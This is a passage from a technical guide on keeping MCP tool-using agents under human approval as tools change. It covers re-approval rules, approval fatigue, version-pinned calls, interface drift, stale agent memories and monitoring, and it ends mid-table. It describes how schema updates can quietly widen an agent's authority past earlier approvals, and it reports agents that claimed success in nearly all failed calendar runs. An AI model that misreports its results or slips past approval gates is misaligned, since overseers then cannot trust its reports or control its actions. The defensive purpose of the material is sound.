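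If a user allowed only certain commands with one interpreter in mind, that restriction no longer determines what may run, because the agent can now choose the interpreter and the same command can do something different in another one. Desktop Commander's release notes, *DesktopCommanderMCP v0.1.35*, present the new argument as a convenience, for example for Windows users who switch between PowerShell and Command Prompt. That was probably the whole intention, but an attacker who wanted the agent to have this choice could have published the same schema.

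A tool update is compatible if the new schema accepts everything the old one accepted, but it needs new approval if the new schema accepts something important that the old one refused. Adding an optional argument, for example, keeps the tool compatible but can require new approval. Making an existing optional argument compulsory breaks some old calls but doesn't let the agent do anything new. Ameur and colleagues point out that browsers already treat compatibility and permission separately, by disabling an extension when an update adds a permission.

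### The SchemaCaps rule step by step

Under SchemaCaps, an approval survives an update only if the new schema allows no new values for any authority-bearing argument. A shell, a file path or a web address that receives data counts as authority-bearing, but a page size does not. The operator, not the supplier, keeps the list of harmless arguments. Any argument not on the list counts as authority-bearing, so a supplier gains nothing by giving a dangerous argument a harmless-sounding name.

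When a server publishes a new tool definition, the client works through these steps:

1. If the server's launch command or reported name has changed, suspend all of its tools.
2. If the operator has moved an argument onto the harmless list since the approval, suspend the tool.
3. If the supplier has dropped a read-only label, or now labels the tool as destructive or as reaching outside systems, suspend the tool.
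4. If the schema is identical, keep the approval.
5. If the old schema makes one argument's permitted values depend on another's, or contains a reference that the client can't resolve, suspend the tool.
6. Go through every argument that is not on the harmless list. Suspend the tool if the old schema would have rejected the argument, if a call can now omit it or leave it null, if its default has changed, or if it has disappeared after being compulsory or having a default. Also suspend the tool if it has started to accept undeclared arguments.
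7. For each remaining argument, suspend the tool unless the client can establish that the old schema allowed every value that the new one allows.
8. Otherwise, keep the approval, attach it to the new schema and add a signed entry to the log.

A suspended tool disappears from the model's tool list, and the client blocks calls to it. The operator can then approve the new version, approve it with a restriction, or reject it.

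Defaults matter in step 6 because an omitted argument still has an effect. If the calendar plugin's `calendar` argument becomes optional, the supplier's server determines whose calendar receives the trip when a call omits it.

Undeclared arguments matter because, without the rule, a supplier could add a dangerous argument in two releases that look harmless. The rule stops the first release, which makes the tool accept any extra field. Otherwise, a second release could declare one of those fields as `webhookUrl`, an address that receives data. That change would look like a restriction because the tool already accepted a field of that name with any content.

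For the calendar plugin, the two tests would give these results:

| Update | Do old calls still work? | Does the approval survive? |
|---|---|---|
| A new optional `attendees` argument emails the itinerary to other people | Yes | No |
| A new optional `colour` argument changes how the entry looks | Yes | Only if the company has listed it as harmless |
| The existing `time_zone` argument becomes compulsory | Not all of them | Yes |
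| The supplier rewords the description | Yes | Yes |

No program can compare every possible pair of schemas correctly, so the client asks for approval when its comparison is inconclusive. Ameur and colleagues tested the rule on 600 generated changes with known answers, of which 330 gave the agent something new. An earlier version let 27 of those through. The corrected version let none through, but it also suspended the tool after 123 of the 270 changes that gave the agent nothing new. That proportion may differ in real updates.

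### How often updates widen a tool's authority

The pilot covered 604 releases of 39 servers between January 2025 and September 2026. Some of the servers were the official reference servers, and the others were among the most downloaded third-party packages on npm. Comparing each release with the next one in the sample gave 565 pairs.

Across those pairs, a tool's input schema changed 1,197 times, and 580 of these changes were backward compatible. Of the compatible changes, 412 allowed a new value on at least one argument, though many of these were trivial, such as a new filter. A program that recognises suspicious argument names flagged 84 of the 412 as widening an authority-bearing argument. Manual checks confirmed 66 of those and found another 10 that the program missed, so at least 76 of the 580 compatible changes (13%) gave the agent more authority.

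All 84 flagged changes came from 6 servers and 20 pairs of releases, and none came from an official server. Two servers produced 62 of them. The one that automates mobile phones added two file-path arguments to 37 tools, and the one that tracks software errors added a server address to 15. An operator could easily go a year without such a change and then get dozens in one release. The servers were not a random sample, and when Ameur and colleagues resampled them, the flagged share of compatible changes ranged from 3.5% to 25.2%. The pilot therefore shows that such updates happen, but gives little indication of how common they are.

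### What clients and scanners do about it

The same researchers surveyed eight products in September 2026. They ran four against a server that changed a file-reading tool mid-session. The change removed a restriction on what the tool could read and added a `webhookUrl` argument, while the name and description stayed the same. For the other four, they relied on source code or documentation.

| Product | Response to a wider schema |
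|---|---|
| The MCP software kits for TypeScript and Python | Use the new schema without a request |
| Vercel AI SDK | Does the same by default, with an optional check that flags any change |
| VS Code | Keeps the approval, which belongs to the tool's name |
| Claude Code | Refreshes the list and matches permissions by tool name, according to its documentation |
| Claude Desktop and Cursor | Not determinable |
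| mcp-scan, a security scanner | Warns about a changed description but not a changed schema |

None of the six products with a known response requested new approval because a tool's authority had grown. This doesn't violate the protocol. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) explains that MCP doesn't require re-approval, and that its change notice only signals that the client's stored list is out of date.

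Operators who want this check have to add it themselves, for example in a proxy between the client and the server. The SchemaCaps prototype added about half a millisecond to each call. A decision on a changed tool usually took 22 milliseconds but could take more than 10 seconds, during which the proxy held the calls.

### How many approval requests each rule produces

Pinning is simpler than SchemaCaps and misses no visible change, but it generates many approval requests. The table gives the pilot's counts for tools that existed before and after an update. The last column shows how often a request concerned one of the 76 confirmed increases in authority.

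| Rule for requesting approval | Requests | Requests per release pair | Compatible widenings missed | Requests about a confirmed increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any change to the schema, description or title | 2,004 | 3.5 | 0 | 1 in 26 |
| Any change to the schema | 1,197 | 2.1 | 0 | 1 in 16 |
| SchemaCaps, with no list of harmless arguments | 645 | 1.1 | 0 | 1 in 8 |
| Any change that is not backward compatible | 617 | 1.1 | 412 | None |

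SchemaCaps and the compatibility rule produce almost the same number of approval requests, but mostly for different changes. At least 412 of the 645 SchemaCaps requests concern compatible updates, which the compatibility rule always lets through. SchemaCaps offsets these requests by letting through updates that only remove something.

SchemaCaps requests fewer approvals than full pinning, but it also lets through every change that affects only a description or title. Such changes accounted for 807 of the 2,004 requests under full pinning. A new description can change which tool the model picks, or hide instructions to it. The operator still needs to check the text separately, although most of that checking could be automated.

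Every rule also treats a new tool as new authority. The pilot's updates added 907 tools, which raises the SchemaCaps total to 1,552 and the full-pinning total to 2,911. These totals count each tool separately, but a client could combine all the changes in a release into one request. An operator of all 39 servers would then have had at most 565 requests under any rule.

### Approval without reading

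An approval request protects the operator only if somebody reads it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary ones. The testers stopped the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

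The testers weren't working on their own systems, and Anthropic published the results to support an automatic check that it was making the default. Judging a command is also different from judging a tool update. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of damage to users' files and found 80 in which the user had let the agent act without asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a client shouldn't treat them as evidence of growing trust.

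People do read some approval requests. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented to them, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. This supports asking users for approval only occasionally, about things they care about, rather than using full pinning and prompting them for even trivial edits.

The content of the approval request also matters. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge an agent's proposed actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. Reviewers approved 55.0% of the forbidden actions with a conventional prompt, but 24.2% with a screen that showed the user's instructions, the exact action and its combined consequence. With that screen, the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and approval of legitimate actions fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. With a plain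 chronological log of the same facts, reviewers approved 32.5% of the forbidden actions, and the difference from 24.2% could be due to chance. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving reviewers the facts rather than from how they are presented.

A good approval request for the calendar plugin would tell the employee that the plugin can now email a customer's itinerary to any address, and that the company has never needed this. That would be more useful than a list of changed schema fields. The employee could then accept the update without the new `attendees` argument. The harness would hide the argument from the model and reject any call that used it, so the company would get the supplier's fixes without allowing these emails.

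A list of harmless arguments also reduces requests, though identifying those arguments by name is risky. The name-matching program would have cut the pilot's 645 requests to 413, but a quarter of the arguments it flagged were harmless, and it missed at least 40% of the authority-bearing ones, including `saveScript`. The travel company has only a few suppliers, so it can label each argument by hand when it first reviews a tool.

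### When a call changes meaning after approval

So far, the update has come before the call. An update can also arrive while an approved call is waiting to run.

In version 1.3 of GitHub's MCP server, calling `create_repository` without the optional `private` field created a public repository. The change request behind version 1.4, *fix(repos): default create_repository to private when visibility omitted* (SamMorrowDrums, 2026), reversed this default because agents could publish source code by accident. GitHub's documentation for version 1.4 (2026) lists private as the default.

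The new default is safer, but rolling back to the old version can change what a pending call does. Suppose a model reads the version 1.4 description and correctly leaves out `private` to get a private repository. While the call awaits a person's approval, an engineer restores version 1.3 because of an unrelated fault. The approved call then creates a public repository. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, reproduced this reversal with the original software. An MCP call contains a tool name and arguments but doesn't identify the version whose description the model read, so the older server can't detect the mistake.

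The same thing can happen without a rollback if old and new copies of a server run side by side during an update. The problem also affects current models and clients. Kim and Kang had OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol prepare calls through Codex, and changed the tool's default while each call waited for permission. In all 12 held calls, the tool used the new default, even though the server had announced the change.

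Writing the value explicitly prevents this particular reversal, because a call with `private` set to true created a private repository in both versions. The travel company's harness could likewise fill in every argument that affects money, visibility or recipients before it shows a call to the customer.

Approvals can go out of date for other reasons. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 security advisories for flaws, all since fixed, in three agent products. In 12, the approval had never covered what the agent executed. In the other 5, the approval stayed in force after the facts behind it changed, such as when a script was rewritten. Santos-Grueiro also withdrew permission for 12 software releases just before agents tried to publish them. A service that checked only whether the software had changed published all 12, while one that checked the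 permission again at publication blocked them all.

The simplest check is to stop the call if anything has a new version number, but this also blocks harmless changes. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data snapshot that an agent is about to promote. An audit note and a failed validation both change the snapshot's version, but only the failed validation makes promotion unsafe. Checking the validation result would tell them apart.

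### Formation-consistent dispatch

Kim and Kang apply a similar idea to tool versions. Their method, formation-consistent dispatch, connects each call to the version that the model saw when it formed the call. It works as follows:

1. Before a release goes into use, an analysis program extracts from the source code what one function does with different arguments. People have reviewed the program's assumptions in advance.
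2. When the model forms a call, the host records the exact tool version and the limits on the call's effect, for example "create project-x, no more visible than private".
3. The host may also record one replacement version, but only if the analysis shows that this particular call would stay within the limits there.
4. The call runs on the original version while that is available. The replacement can take over only after the operator has retired the original and no earlier call on it remains unfinished.
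5. Just before the action, a final check confirms that the running software is a version on the record.
6. If no recorded version is available, the call stops, and the model has to form a new one for approval.

Nobody can add a replacement to the record later. A person who approved the call under one version, and perhaps one named successor, has not approved other versions the supplier publishes later.

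To compare the method with simpler policies, Kim and Kang prepared two calls under GitHub's version 1.4 and tried each three times. One call set `private` to true, and the other omitted it. They then retired version 1.4, which left only version 1.3.

| Policy | Explicitly private calls completed | Calls with the field omitted completed | New approvals needed | Public repositories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
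| Pin each call to its exact version | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Refuse all calls on the other version | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Allow all calls on the other version | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 | 0 |

Six calls cannot show how often the method would help in practice, and Kim and Kang chose the two calls because the versions treat them differently. The comparison does show that approving or rejecting a whole release is too coarse, because the same release can be safe for one call and unsafe for another.

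The method adds less than half a millisecond per call on a single machine, but throughput fell to 63% of normal on three cloud machines handling 32 requests at once. Writing the analysis is probably the larger burden. Kim and Kang wrote one for each of four tools and applied them to 32 releases. Twenty-nine needed no further work, and the other three had reorganised code that a person had to review. The method also requires the tool's source code, which the travel company doesn't have for the hotel agent.

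For most operators, pinning each pending call to its tool version and asking for approval again after an update is good enough. Having to reconfirm one trip is a minor inconvenience for a customer. The more elaborate method makes sense where hundreds of approved jobs wait for hours or days and the operator can't postpone an update until they finish.

### Changed behaviour behind an identical schema

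A tool's schema describes its inputs, so a supplier can change what the tool does without changing the schema. Kim and Kang found real examples of this. DBHub, a database server, has a read-only mode, but in version 0.22.2 a certain call still changed the database. Version 0.22.6 refused the same call. Two versions of the reference Git server also had the same relevant description, but the older one could create a file when it received a specially written argument. Both updates were security fixes. A hostile supplier could make a tool less safe in the same way, and in the SchemaCaps demonstration every rule failed against a tool that changed its behaviour while keeping the same schema.

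Requesting approval for each new version number would catch some of these changes, provided the supplier issues a new number for them. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, recommends this along with storing hashes of the approved definitions, keeping a permanent log of changes and monitoring what tools do. Like a schema comparison, a hash of the definition misses changes in a tool's behaviour that leave its definition the same. For a local tool, the operator can instead compare hashes of the installed files, as with pinned installations, and then read or test whatever has changed.

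An operator can judge a remote tool only by its behaviour. The travel company can send fixed requests with known answers every night, but a tool that misbehaves only for certain customers, or only after a certain date, would pass. Limits outside the tool can prevent some of the harm these tests miss. If the calendar plugin can connect only to the calendar service, a hidden change can't send itineraries directly anywhere else, whatever the schema allows.

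### A decision table for the operator

The travel company could apply the following rules to each update. Where two rows apply, it follows the stricter one.

| What has changed | Existing approval | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| The server's owner, name, address or launch command | Suspended for all its tools | Confirms the change with the supplier through a separate channel |
| A new tool | None | Reviews it like any other candidate, and hides it until then |
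| A new value on an authority-bearing argument, including a new default | Suspended | Asks an employee, with the consequence in plain words and the option to block the new value |
| A new value on an argument from the harmless list | Stands | Logs the change |
| A schema that only removes options | Stands | Tests whether the agents' usual calls still work |
| A reworded description | Stands once the text passes a check | Scans for hidden instructions, and tests which tool the agents choose |
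| A schema that the checker can't compare | Suspended | Asks an employee |
| New code behind the same schema, in a local tool | Stands only for the old files | Tests the new files, and reads the changes if the tool can pay, send or delete |
| Possible new behaviour in a remote tool, with no visible change | Stands, within fixed limits | Sends test requests on a schedule, and suspends the tool if an answer is wrong |
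| Any new version while an approved call is waiting | Void for that call | Finishes the call on the old version, or has the agent form it again and asks the customer |

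## Keeping agents working after interfaces change

An honest update can pass every approval rule and still make the travel company's agents worse at booking trips. Suppose the calendar plugin's supplier rewrites a few tool descriptions and adds a tool that lists public holidays. The old calls still work and the plugin gains no sensitive access, but the records agent may now take more steps to reach the same calendar entry, or get it wrong. Interface drift is this kind of change, in which a tool's description, schema or neighbouring tools change after deployment but what the tool does stays the same.

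### How much outside tools change

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,869 remote MCP servers from the hosting platform Smithery every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. The most common errors were "bad request" and "internal server error". Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to compatibility problems caused by updates, though an abandoned server can return the same errors.

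They also followed the version histories of 515 servers published on npm. By the latest version, suppliers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%, a total of 54.6%. These figures cover each server's whole history and are not yearly rates. The average number of tools, the number of arguments and the length of descriptions all grew over that time.

### What the changes did to 12 models

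Liu and colleagues ran a controlled test using 123 servers with 1,272 tools. They had Claude Opus 4.5 edit the servers' code in rounds, making one kind of change per round while preserving the original functions. Twelve models attempted 201 tasks on the original servers, after three rounds of edits, and after five. Another language model scored each run from 1 to 10 on how well it fulfilled its task.

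| Model | Original servers | After five rounds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.16 | +2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.93 | +2.3% |

Nine of the 12 models declined. The three that didn't had low scores to begin with, so they had less to lose.

Adding a tool lowered the grade most, by 0.96 points. Adding a tool and rewriting its neighbours' descriptions lowered it by 0.90, and rewriting a description alone lowered it by 0.81. Removing a tool lowered it by only 0.13, while replacing a tool or dropping arguments raised it slightly. These figures are rough because, when a server had several changes, Liu and colleagues divided the effect equally among them.

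A seemingly harmless edit to a tool's description can make an agent perform worse. In one task, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai using a ticket tool that accepted either city names or station codes. With the original description, the agent searched by city, found every train and got full marks. The new description mentioned another tool that looks up station codes, so the agent looked up the codes, searched between just two stations and missed the other trains, which halved its grade.

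The design probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues wrote the tasks for the original servers and kept those that agents could complete there, so any change moved the agents away from conditions that were known to work. In a smaller test with real older versions of 50 servers, GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 with the current versions and 6.63 with the older ones. Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation that real updates cause the same problem, but the agents did better with the newer software, so the result shows only that the version matters.

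Newer models still struggle when tools change, though the evidence doesn't show whether the changes hurt their performance less than that of older models. For *Δτ-Bench*, Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) built services in 42 domains and renamed, split and merged the services' tools over six successive versions. GPT-5.5 running in Codex completed 42.3% of tasks, Gemini 3.6 Flash 41.7% and Claude Sonnet 5 30.0%. The benchmark is hard even without changes, and the published scores don't compare each model's performance before and after the changes. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) counts calls to commands that a change has made invalid. Claude Sonnet 5 made 2.33 such calls per task, only slightly fewer than Sonnet 4.5 (2.38), while Gemini 3.5 Flash made 0.93.

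### Validating and repairing calls

The operator can't stop suppliers from changing their interfaces, but the harness can catch many of the bad calls that result. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, tested a method that needs no retraining:

1. The harness shows the model each tool in a compact standard form, with its name, description, and required arguments and their types.
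2. When the model writes a call, a program checks the tool's name, the required arguments and their structure. A valid call goes ahead.
3. If the call names no tool, the harness asks the model to try again with the tools it can see.
4. If the call is still invalid, the harness sends the model the conversation, the current definition of the chosen tool, the faulty call and a list of its errors. The model gets one chance to correct the call, if possible with only that tool available.

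The experiments used three kinds of interface change. Description changes added outdated examples with old argument names, schema changes renamed arguments, and candidate-set changes added tools whose descriptions overlapped with the correct tool's. The main model was Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. It worked on 300 conversations from one benchmark and 200 single requests from another, where the changes were more severe.

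| Method, with changed interfaces | Accuracy on conversations | Accuracy on single requests |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.717 | 0.580 |
| Plain retry | 0.727 | 0.610 |
| Retry after a warning and a list of tool names | 0.753 | 0.625 |
| Validate and repair | 0.813 | 0.805 |

The retry figures come from separate runs, in which the full method scored 0.813 and 0.795. Plain retry is a weak baseline because the experiment used settings that make a model give nearly the same answer each time. The third row is a fairer comparison, and it suggests that the list of specific errors accounts for most of the improvement.

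Repair recovered 19 of the 22 conversations and 33 of the 45 single requests that the changes had broken, and it broke no call that was already correct. About a third of the improvements on conversations and a quarter of those on single requests were unrelated to the interface changes, because they fixed mistakes that the model also made with the original interface.

The method used 33% more tokens on conversations and 47% more on single requests. A repair took 13 seconds on average, but only about a quarter of requests in the timed run needed one, so repairs added an average of roughly 3.5 seconds per request to the typical 9.3 seconds.

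The interface changes were synthetic, and the method's benefit varied with the model. The larger Qwen3.5-35B improved from 0.635 to 0.845 on the single requests. Llama-4-Scout improved only from 0.635 to 0.665, because it often failed to name a tool even when asked again. The changes barely affected GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy fell from 0.865 to 0.840 and rose to 0.860 with repair, a gain that chance could explain. An operator with a strong model would probably gain much less from repair than the headline figures, but keeping the check adds little computation because it runs only ordinary code on most calls.

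### Why an added tool does more harm than a renamed argument

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested each kind of change separately on the conversations. Adding one tool lowered accuracy by 4.7 percentage points, almost as much as all three changes together (5.0). Outdated descriptions lowered it by 1.3 points and renamed arguments by 0.7.

The model reads the current schema before each call, so it can copy an argument's new name. An extra tool makes the task harder because the model has to work out which of two similar descriptions fits the request. Each conversation in this experiment started with only one tool, so the model didn't have to choose between tools until the second was added. Going from 40 tools to 41 might matter much less.

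Still, added tools were the most harmful change in MCPEvol-Bench, where agents already had about 26 tools per task. Qiao and colleagues found that agents had too many tools to choose from. GPT-5.5 in Codex retrieved 90% of the tools it needed for a task, but only about one in five of the tools it retrieved was relevant. Another model completed more tasks when it was given only the relevant, current tools. Telling it the best order in which to use them brought no further improvement.

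The operator should therefore keep each agent's tool list short, which also avoids name collisions. A new tool should stay off the list until a job needs it, even if the tool has passed review. If a calendar release fixes a bug and adds a holiday tool, the travel company can install the release and hide the new tool from the records agent.

Changes to tool descriptions had a large effect in MCPEvol-Bench but very little in the other experiment. MCPEvol-Bench used longer tasks, where a new phrase in a description can change the agent's whole plan, as it did with the train tickets. A program that checks calls one at a time won't detect this, because every call in the worse plan is valid.

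### When the protocol itself changes

An agent can also lose access to a tool that nobody has edited if the operator's client and the supplier's server stop using the same version of MCP. The revision of 28 July 2026 made this possible. Under the previous revision, every connection had to begin with a handshake, an exchange of opening messages (Vaswani, 2026, *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*). The new revision removed the handshake and sessions, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog. It is stateless, so each request stands alone and carries its own protocol version and the client's capabilities.

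Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, measured how far suppliers had moved to the revised protocol. They drew 1,000 remote servers at random from the official registry and sent each one an old-style handshake and a new-style request, first on 24 October and again on 24 November. Many servers required credentials or didn't respond.

| Servers whose version was visible | October | November |
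|---|---|---|
| Old protocol only | 499 (79.7%) | 400 (72.9%) |
| Both | 98 (15.7%) | 123 (22.4%) |
| New protocol only | 29 (4.6%) | 26 (4.7%) |

Part of that decline came from old servers becoming unreachable, many of them on one host. Of the 422 servers that used only the old protocol in October and were still visible in November, 27 had added the new protocol and none had dropped the old one. The true number of additions may be lower, because 17 of the 27 had rejected the October request for lacking credentials and may already have supported the new protocol.

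In November, a client that supported only the new protocol could not have connected to 73% of the visible servers, compared with about 5% for a client that supported only the old one. Wang and colleagues therefore advise clients to keep the old handshake as a fallback. An operator who upgrades a client library should check that it still includes this fallback. MCP's specification sets no date for retiring the old versions, and the Agentic AI Foundation describes a new policy of giving at least 12 months' notice before removing a deprecated feature from the protocol.

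### Memories of tools that have changed

Many agents keep records of past work, such as earlier conversations, notes, or skills they wrote themselves. These save effort while the tools stay the same. When a tool changes, records about it become wrong, and Du (2026) observes in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* that few systems note which version of a tool a memory refers to. A false memory can also keep an agent from discovering that it is false. For example, an agent that has noted that a certain argument always causes errors will avoid it, and so never learn that the supplier has fixed the fault.

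*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested six low-cost models on a simulated calendar, task list and mail service. After an agent completed a task successfully, the experimenters changed one detail of the interface without announcing it and gave the agent a similar task. In one case, they renamed the calendar's `attendees` argument to `guests`. The new definition was in the prompt, but the agent still wrote `attendees`. The service ignored the unknown argument and saved a meeting with no participants, and the agent told the user that it had scheduled the event.

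| Agent's experience | Success with full documentation | Success when the documentation omits a value's meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88–100% | 63% |
| With the current version | 100% | 100% |
| With the version before the change | 26–49% | 23% |

Renamed arguments are nearly harmless only to an agent that has never used the old name. Success fell with experience, from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten. Agents with full documentation reported success in 347 of 348 failed runs. Outdated written notes and skills did less damage than earlier calls in the conversation, but still lowered success by 20 to 30 percentage points compared with up-to-date ones.

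The remedies differed widely in effect:

| Addition to the later task | Success with full documentation | Success with incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 23% |
| A notice that the service has changed | 50% | Not reported |
| A standing instruction to read the documentation | 29% | Not reported |
| The same instruction next to the request | 99% | 25% |
| An instruction to read back the saved result and correct it | 91% | 69% |

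Of these methods, only reading back the result helped much when the documentation was incomplete. It took 6.5 model calls per task with full documentation and 10.6 with incomplete documentation, compared with about 3 for an agent whose experience was current.

The harness can catch some stale calls with less work by rejecting any argument missing from the current schema. A call with `attendees` then fails before it reaches the service, and the repair step can supply `guests`. Xu and colleagues did not test this approach, and it can't catch a change in an argument's meaning. Suppose the calendar plugin starts to read an event's length in seconds instead of minutes. If the records agent still enters a four-hour flight as 240, the customer's calendar will show a four-minute flight. Only a check of the saved entry would reveal the mistake.

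Deleting every memory after an update would discard much that still works. Qiao and colleagues compared three ways of maintaining a library of skills as tools changed. With GPT-5.5, agents completed 40.8% of tasks when a program revised only the affected skills, 39.6% with no revisions and 39.0% when the program rebuilt the library each time. The differences are small, but revising only the affected skills used 30% fewer tokens than rebuilding. When a tool disappeared, the program deactivated the skills that relied on it but kept them in case the tool came back.

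Finding the affected skills takes care because many changes don't matter. A new version number matters if the skill installs that version, but not if the number appears only in a comment. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, had a model list what each skill depends on, and checked only those items. A monitor without that list raised false alarms in 40% of cases, while theirs raised none in 599 cases and, with the best model, caught 76% of known problems. Telling a model which assumption had failed raised its success rate at repairing a skill in one attempt from 10% to 78%. That test mostly checked whether the new value had replaced the old one, so some repaired skills might still not work.

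### A staged update

For an update that has passed the approval rules, the travel company could proceed as follows:

1. Compare the old and new interfaces, including tool lists, descriptions, arguments, defaults and protocol versions. Read the release notes for changes that a schema can't show, such as new units.
2. Find the prompts, notes and skills that mention anything that has changed. Prepare corrected copies and keep the old ones.
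3. Run a fixed set of tasks with both versions, and add at least one test for each change in the release notes.
4. Send a small share of new bookings to the new version, and keep each booking on the version it started with.
5. Increase the share in steps, and keep the old version ready until the new one has handled all bookings for a few weeks.

Tests based on release notes can catch many wrong repairs that tests with typical inputs miss. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied repairs to programs after 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and SQLite. A check with typical inputs passed 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding one input based on the release note cut this to 6.5%, and adding up to three inputs from a language model that had seen the note did almost as well (7.0%). The gain was smaller for whole programs written by GPT-5.6 Luna. Few of these programs were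 wrong, but among the wrong ones that ran without errors, the check passed 71% with typical inputs and 48% with the extra input.

Suppose the flight-search supplier announces that it will return some fares in the airline's own currency. The usual Lisbon–Oslo test might return only fares in euros and pass without checking the change. A test with a fare in Norwegian kroner would show whether the planning agent mistakes 2,400 kroner for €2,400.

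Release notes and version numbers don't show every change to a tool. *ProbeID* (2026) describes repeated test calls to tools on 16 servers over several weeks. Seven tools began to give different responses even though every server still reported the same version. Scheduled tests of remote tools therefore have to continue between announced updates.

Trying an update on a small number of bookings limits the harm if the update is bad, but it also makes a rise in failures harder to detect. Suppose 2% of bookings normally fail, and the company reverts an update if at least four of the first 50 bookings fail. If the update raises the failure rate to 10%, the company will revert it about 75% of the time. If the rate only doubles to 4%, the company will revert it about 14% of the time. If the rate doesn't change, the company will still revert the update about 2% of the time. To count failures, the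 company has to check the bookings against the suppliers' records, because an agent that still uses the tool the old way will report most of its failures as successes.

Rolling back a local tool means restoring its old files, tool list, prompts and notes together. Restoring only the plugin would leave the records agent with notes for the newer version, which would cause the same kind of error in reverse. Bookings already under way on the new version should finish there if that is safe.

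The company can't restore an old version of a remote service unless the supplier still runs it. But if a flight search or payment supplier renames an argument or changes a unit, an engineer can translate the change inside the company's own wrapper, so that the agents see the same tool as before and their memories stay correct. For the hotel agent, the company can fall back on another hotel supplier it has already tested, or have an employee make bookings by phone.

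## Detecting failures in use and withdrawing a tool

Some failures still reach customers despite reviews, tests and staged updates. An engineer can trace the overpriced Oslo trip to the missing tax only if the harness saved the flight-search supplier's original reply, because the agent's own summary would show just two prices and a bad choice.

### What to record for each call

| Record | Example from the Oslo trip | Question it helps to answer |
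|---|---|---|
| Tool, supplier and version | Flight-search wrapper 4.2, and the supplier's address | Did the failures start with an update? |
| Description and schema that the model read | A saved copy, identified by its hash | Did the model misread the definition, or was the definition wrong? |
| Arguments as sent | Lisbon to Oslo, 12 March, one adult | Did the model write a bad call? |
| Original reply, time and error status | €240, with no tax field | Did the supplier send a wrong value? |
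| Receiving agents | Planning, then booking | Who else relied on the value? |
| External effects | Charge reference, booking reference, idempotency key | What may need undoing? |
| Approvals | The customer's confirmation, and the employee's approval of the wrapper | Did the action go beyond what somebody allowed? |

Each entry also needs the trip number and the number of the call that led to it, so that an engineer can trace a charge back to its fare. Because a remote tool can change without a new version number, the harness should save the tool's description and schema whenever they change and attach their hash to every call, which takes little space.

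Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much fuller records help. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, recording each agent's complete input and output, its tool calls and the system's configuration. A model that searched these records identified the step responsible for the failure in 30% of runs. This fell to 19% without the agents' inputs, and to 17% without the inputs and the configuration. Re-running the system from suspect steps raised the figure to 33%. The model had the correct answer to each task, which an engineer investigating a live failure often lacks. Without that answer, the 30% fell to 26%.

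### What uptime monitoring misses

An uptime monitor sends a request every minute or so and raises an alarm if no answer comes. It would have shown the flight-search API as healthy throughout the weeks when fares arrived without tax. Other checks look at different things:

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Uptime request | Outages and slow replies | Any wrong reply that arrives on time |
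| Scheduled test call with a known answer | Changed units, missing fields, cut-off lists | Faults that affect only live data or certain customers |
| Comparison with an independent source | Stale, incomplete or miscalculated values | Errors that both sources share |
| Comparison of the company's records with the supplier's statement | Duplicate charges, and bookings the company doesn't know about | Bad information that led to no action |
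| Review of who used each credential, and for what | A thief using the tool's access | Misuse that resembles normal work |

Last month's exchange rate is easy to check against a known answer. Fares change by the hour, so the company has to check them by looking up the same flight with the airline at about the same time. Small differences are normal, but if the supplier's price is always lower by a similar percentage, it probably leaves out a tax or fee.

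A modest number of comparisons finds common faults quickly and rare ones slowly. Suppose the company compares 20 randomly chosen fares a day. If 5% of fares are wrong, the chance of catching at least one is 64% on the first day (1 − 0.95^20) and 87% by the second. If only 1% are wrong, the chance is 18% on the first day and about 76% after a week. The company could raise those odds by comparing more of the fares that customers buy, where an error costs money.

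### Classifying a failure by its symptom or its cause

Once a check or a complaint has revealed a failure, the next job is to work out what kind it is. MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, sorts failures by what an observer can see in the log. Mert Cemri and colleagues first built it from more than 150 failed attempts, according to *More Robust Multi-Agent Systems*. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) puts the number of runs behind it at over 1,600. It has 14 failure modes in three categories:

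| Category | Failure modes | Example in the travel system |
|---|---|---|
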